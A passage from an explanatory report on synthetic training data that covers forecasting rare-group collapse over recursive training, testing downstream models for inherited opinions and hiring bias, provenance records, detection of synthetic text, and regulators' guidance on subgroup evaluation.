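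These figures assume that the checker can recognise each case reliably. Suppose a classifier finds every true instance but also flags 1% of other outputs by mistake. In 3,000 outputs, it would flag about 3 true instances of a 1-in-1,000 case and about 30 false ones. The checker must also use the same sampling settings that produced the training data, since a lower temperature could make the case much rarer.

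### Forecasting losses over six rounds

A count describes the current round, but a developer may want to know whether a rare case will survive later rounds. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, November 2026) proposes a way to forecast this without running the full sequence of rounds at every setting.

In their experiments, each generator learned from 128 examples, a mix of newly drawn real ones and outputs of the previous generator. The researchers defined a rare group and, within it, a core of its most typical members. A chain of generators counted as failed if, after six rounds, the core had less than half of its original share. In many experiments, the researchers added random noise to some of the synthetic examples before the next generator learned from them.

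The forecast has four steps:

1. Run short chains at a few settings and save the generators' outputs.
2. Use those outputs and real data to build training sets with known numbers of rare examples. Train a new generator on each set for one round, then measure how often it produces the rare group and its core.
3. For each possible number of rare examples in one training set, calculate the probability of every possible number in the next. Suppose the next set has 40 real examples, 5% of them rare, and 88 synthetic ones, 3% of them rare. It will contain about 4.6 rare examples on average, but the actual number will vary by chance.
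4. Apply these probabilities for six rounds, then calculate how often the final generator would fail.

In symbols, the forecast risk is

R = μ P₀ P₁ P₂ P₃ P₄ P₅ h

Here μ gives the probability of starting with each possible number of rare examples, each P gives the probabilities of moving from one number to another in a single round, and h gives the probability of failure for each final number. The calibration draws on more than one round, because the short chains in the first step included outputs from as late as the fifth round.

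Zhang, Du and Luhan fixed their forecasts before running the chains that tested them. They first tried ten types of generator on points in a plane. For nine of the ten, the forecast risk was off by an average of 2.60 to 5.69 percentage points. In one setting, they predicted that 25.6% of chains would fail, and 26.4% did.

The tenth type, a standard DDIM diffusion model, had an average error of 16.38 points. It produced more and more outliers, which by the sixth round made up 47.4% of the points it generated on the rare side. The method assumes that a generator responds to a given number of rare examples in much the same way every round, which this one did not. Changing how the model sampled reduced the error to 4.91 points.

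To detect such drift in advance, the researchers tracked how the core's share of the rare group changed between the third and fifth rounds. Four of five further generators counted as stable on this test, but only two of those four met all the accuracy criteria, and the other two narrowly missed. The test also requires running several rounds, which reduces the benefit of forecasting from a single round.

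They then used small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the "rare" group at 20% of the source. The table shows the share of chains that failed, alongside the forecast and a simpler prediction that assumes each generator reproduces the proportions of T-shirts and bags in its training set.

| Noise added to synthetic pictures | Real pictures per round, out of 128 | Chains that failed | Forecast | Simpler prediction |
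|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| No | 72 | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Yes | 72 | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| Yes | 112 | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The forecasts were closer in every row. But a developer who only wanted to know whether the risk was above 20% would have got the right answer from either method.

The bags also show that counting a group can miss a loss within it. With noise and 72 real pictures per round, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags after six rounds, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise made some T-shirts look like bags and made typical bags look less typical. Similarly, the number of patients with a rare illness in a hospital's data could stay level while their records became less like those of real patients.

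The forecast has to be recalibrated whenever the process changes. A forecast that used generators' responses to data without noise put the risk in the third row at 8.8%, when it was 35.4%. Calibration also requires many training runs. In earlier tests on the same kind of pictures without noise, Zhang, Du and Luhan trained 5,694 generators to get an average error of 3.96 points. Estimating the risk from complete chains took 18,816 training runs and had a larger error of 6.36 points. But even thousands of runs would be impractical for a large language model, and they did not test language models of any size.

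### Testing the trained model's opinions and choices

Training can exaggerate a majority opinion even if the data passes every check. A developer can test for this by asking the downstream model the questions from the source survey and comparing its answers with the original respondents' answers. The developer should sample many answers to each question, because the most probable answer alone doesn't show the minority's share. About 900 samples are enough to estimate a 70% share to within three points.

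Those 900 answers give a precise result for only one wording of one question. Liu and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options can reverse a model's apparent opinion, so a tester should vary both the order and the wording. The tester should also try the finished product's system prompt, since a trait may appear with one prompt and not another.

Questions about a model's opinions can miss bias in its behavior. A developer could test for this bias by giving the model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then comparing its hiring decisions and recommended salaries. This would reveal a link between names and outcomes even if the model's answers to direct questions reject stereotypes.

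It also helps to train a second copy of the same starting model on the source data. Without this comparison, a tester can't tell whether a political leaning came from the synthetic data or from the model's earlier training.

Direct tests can still miss preferences on subjects they don't cover. They may also miss traces of earlier opinions. Such traces made some of Liu and colleagues' models change their answers much more readily after a little further training.

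### Records of a dataset's origin

Reading the training data or filtering it for political or offensive words would not catch a preference passed on through subliminal learning. If records of the data's origin identify the teacher model, a developer can test the teacher's opinions and choices, then test the student for the same traits. The records can also show whether the two models started as copies of the same model, which makes subliminal learning more likely. The student still needs testing because the records cannot show whether a trait was passed on.

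A draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), advises manufacturers to document how they generated synthetic data and why it suits its purpose, and to consider tagging the data as synthetic when they create it. It also recommends that they record the data's origin and every later change, so that they can trace a device fault to its cause. With such records, a developer who finds an unwanted trait in a model could identify every dataset that came from the same teacher. Tags would also make it easier to keep the original human data separate and give it more weight in later rounds of training.

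A developer who buys or collects text without these records can try to estimate whether models wrote it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) combines three signs of synthetic text: a narrow vocabulary, fewer rare word sequences, and unusually similar predictability scores from three small language models. Its combined score measures how far a collection differs from a sample of older human text.

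The score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, with little loss of accuracy on text from generators it had not been developed on. An early version raised four times as many false alarms as intended, until the researchers changed how they set the threshold. Even a correct alarm would not identify the teacher or its traits. A developer who removes more suspicious text than the synthetic share will also lose some human writing. The method still depends on a basic record of origin showing that the comparison text dates from before generative models became common.

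### Official guidance

Regulators and statistical offices have published advice on synthetic data, but none of the official documents described here contains a binding requirement for separate results for each subgroup. The IMDRF draft states that it is neither regulation nor guidance, and IMDRF was collecting comments on it until July 2026. IMDRF does ask manufacturers in the draft to consider how underrepresented groups appear in their data and to tell users about any gaps.

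In *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) present questions for manufacturers from a working group convened by the UK medicines and devices regulator (the MHRA) and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank. They ask whether the source data represents the intended patients, whether the generator may amplify bias, and whether relationships between columns match those in real data. They also ask what safeguards prevent model collapse when manufacturers use synthetic data in several rounds of training. These questions could lead a manufacturer to test subgroups, but the document does not require such tests and says that it is not official MHRA guidance.

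Reich and colleagues also advise manufacturers to put accuracy ahead of differential privacy when generating data for medical devices, and to protect patients by restricting who can use the data. This would avoid the damage that privacy noise does to small groups, but it would not suit a statistical agency that wants to publish its synthetic data.

Documents from statistical offices deal more with terms and uses. *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026), written for Statistics Netherlands, proposes reserving the word "synthetic" for data from a model fitted to individual records. Data built from published averages and similar summaries would be called "simulated", so that users don't expect it to contain complex relationships. *Opening up access to official data with Low Fidelity Synthetic Data* describes four checks used by Research Data Scotland,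 which cover whether users can tell that the data is synthetic, whether its structure resembles the original, whether it discloses confidential information, and whether documentation explains how it was made. None of the four concerns subgroups, though this matters less for data meant to resemble the original only roughly.

The Australian research organisation Digital Health CRC makes the most explicit request for subgroup results. Its *Evaluating Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Health Data*, part of a draft framework, calls poor accuracy for subpopulations the most common failure. It says evaluators should report every measure of similarity, and the results of models trained on synthetic data and tested on real data, both overall and by important clinical or demographic characteristics. A sample approval form includes a box to confirm that someone has checked important subgroups, such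 as those defined by age, sex, ethnicity and hospital site. The document sets no limit on how much worse the results for one group may be, so each approval committee would have to decide.
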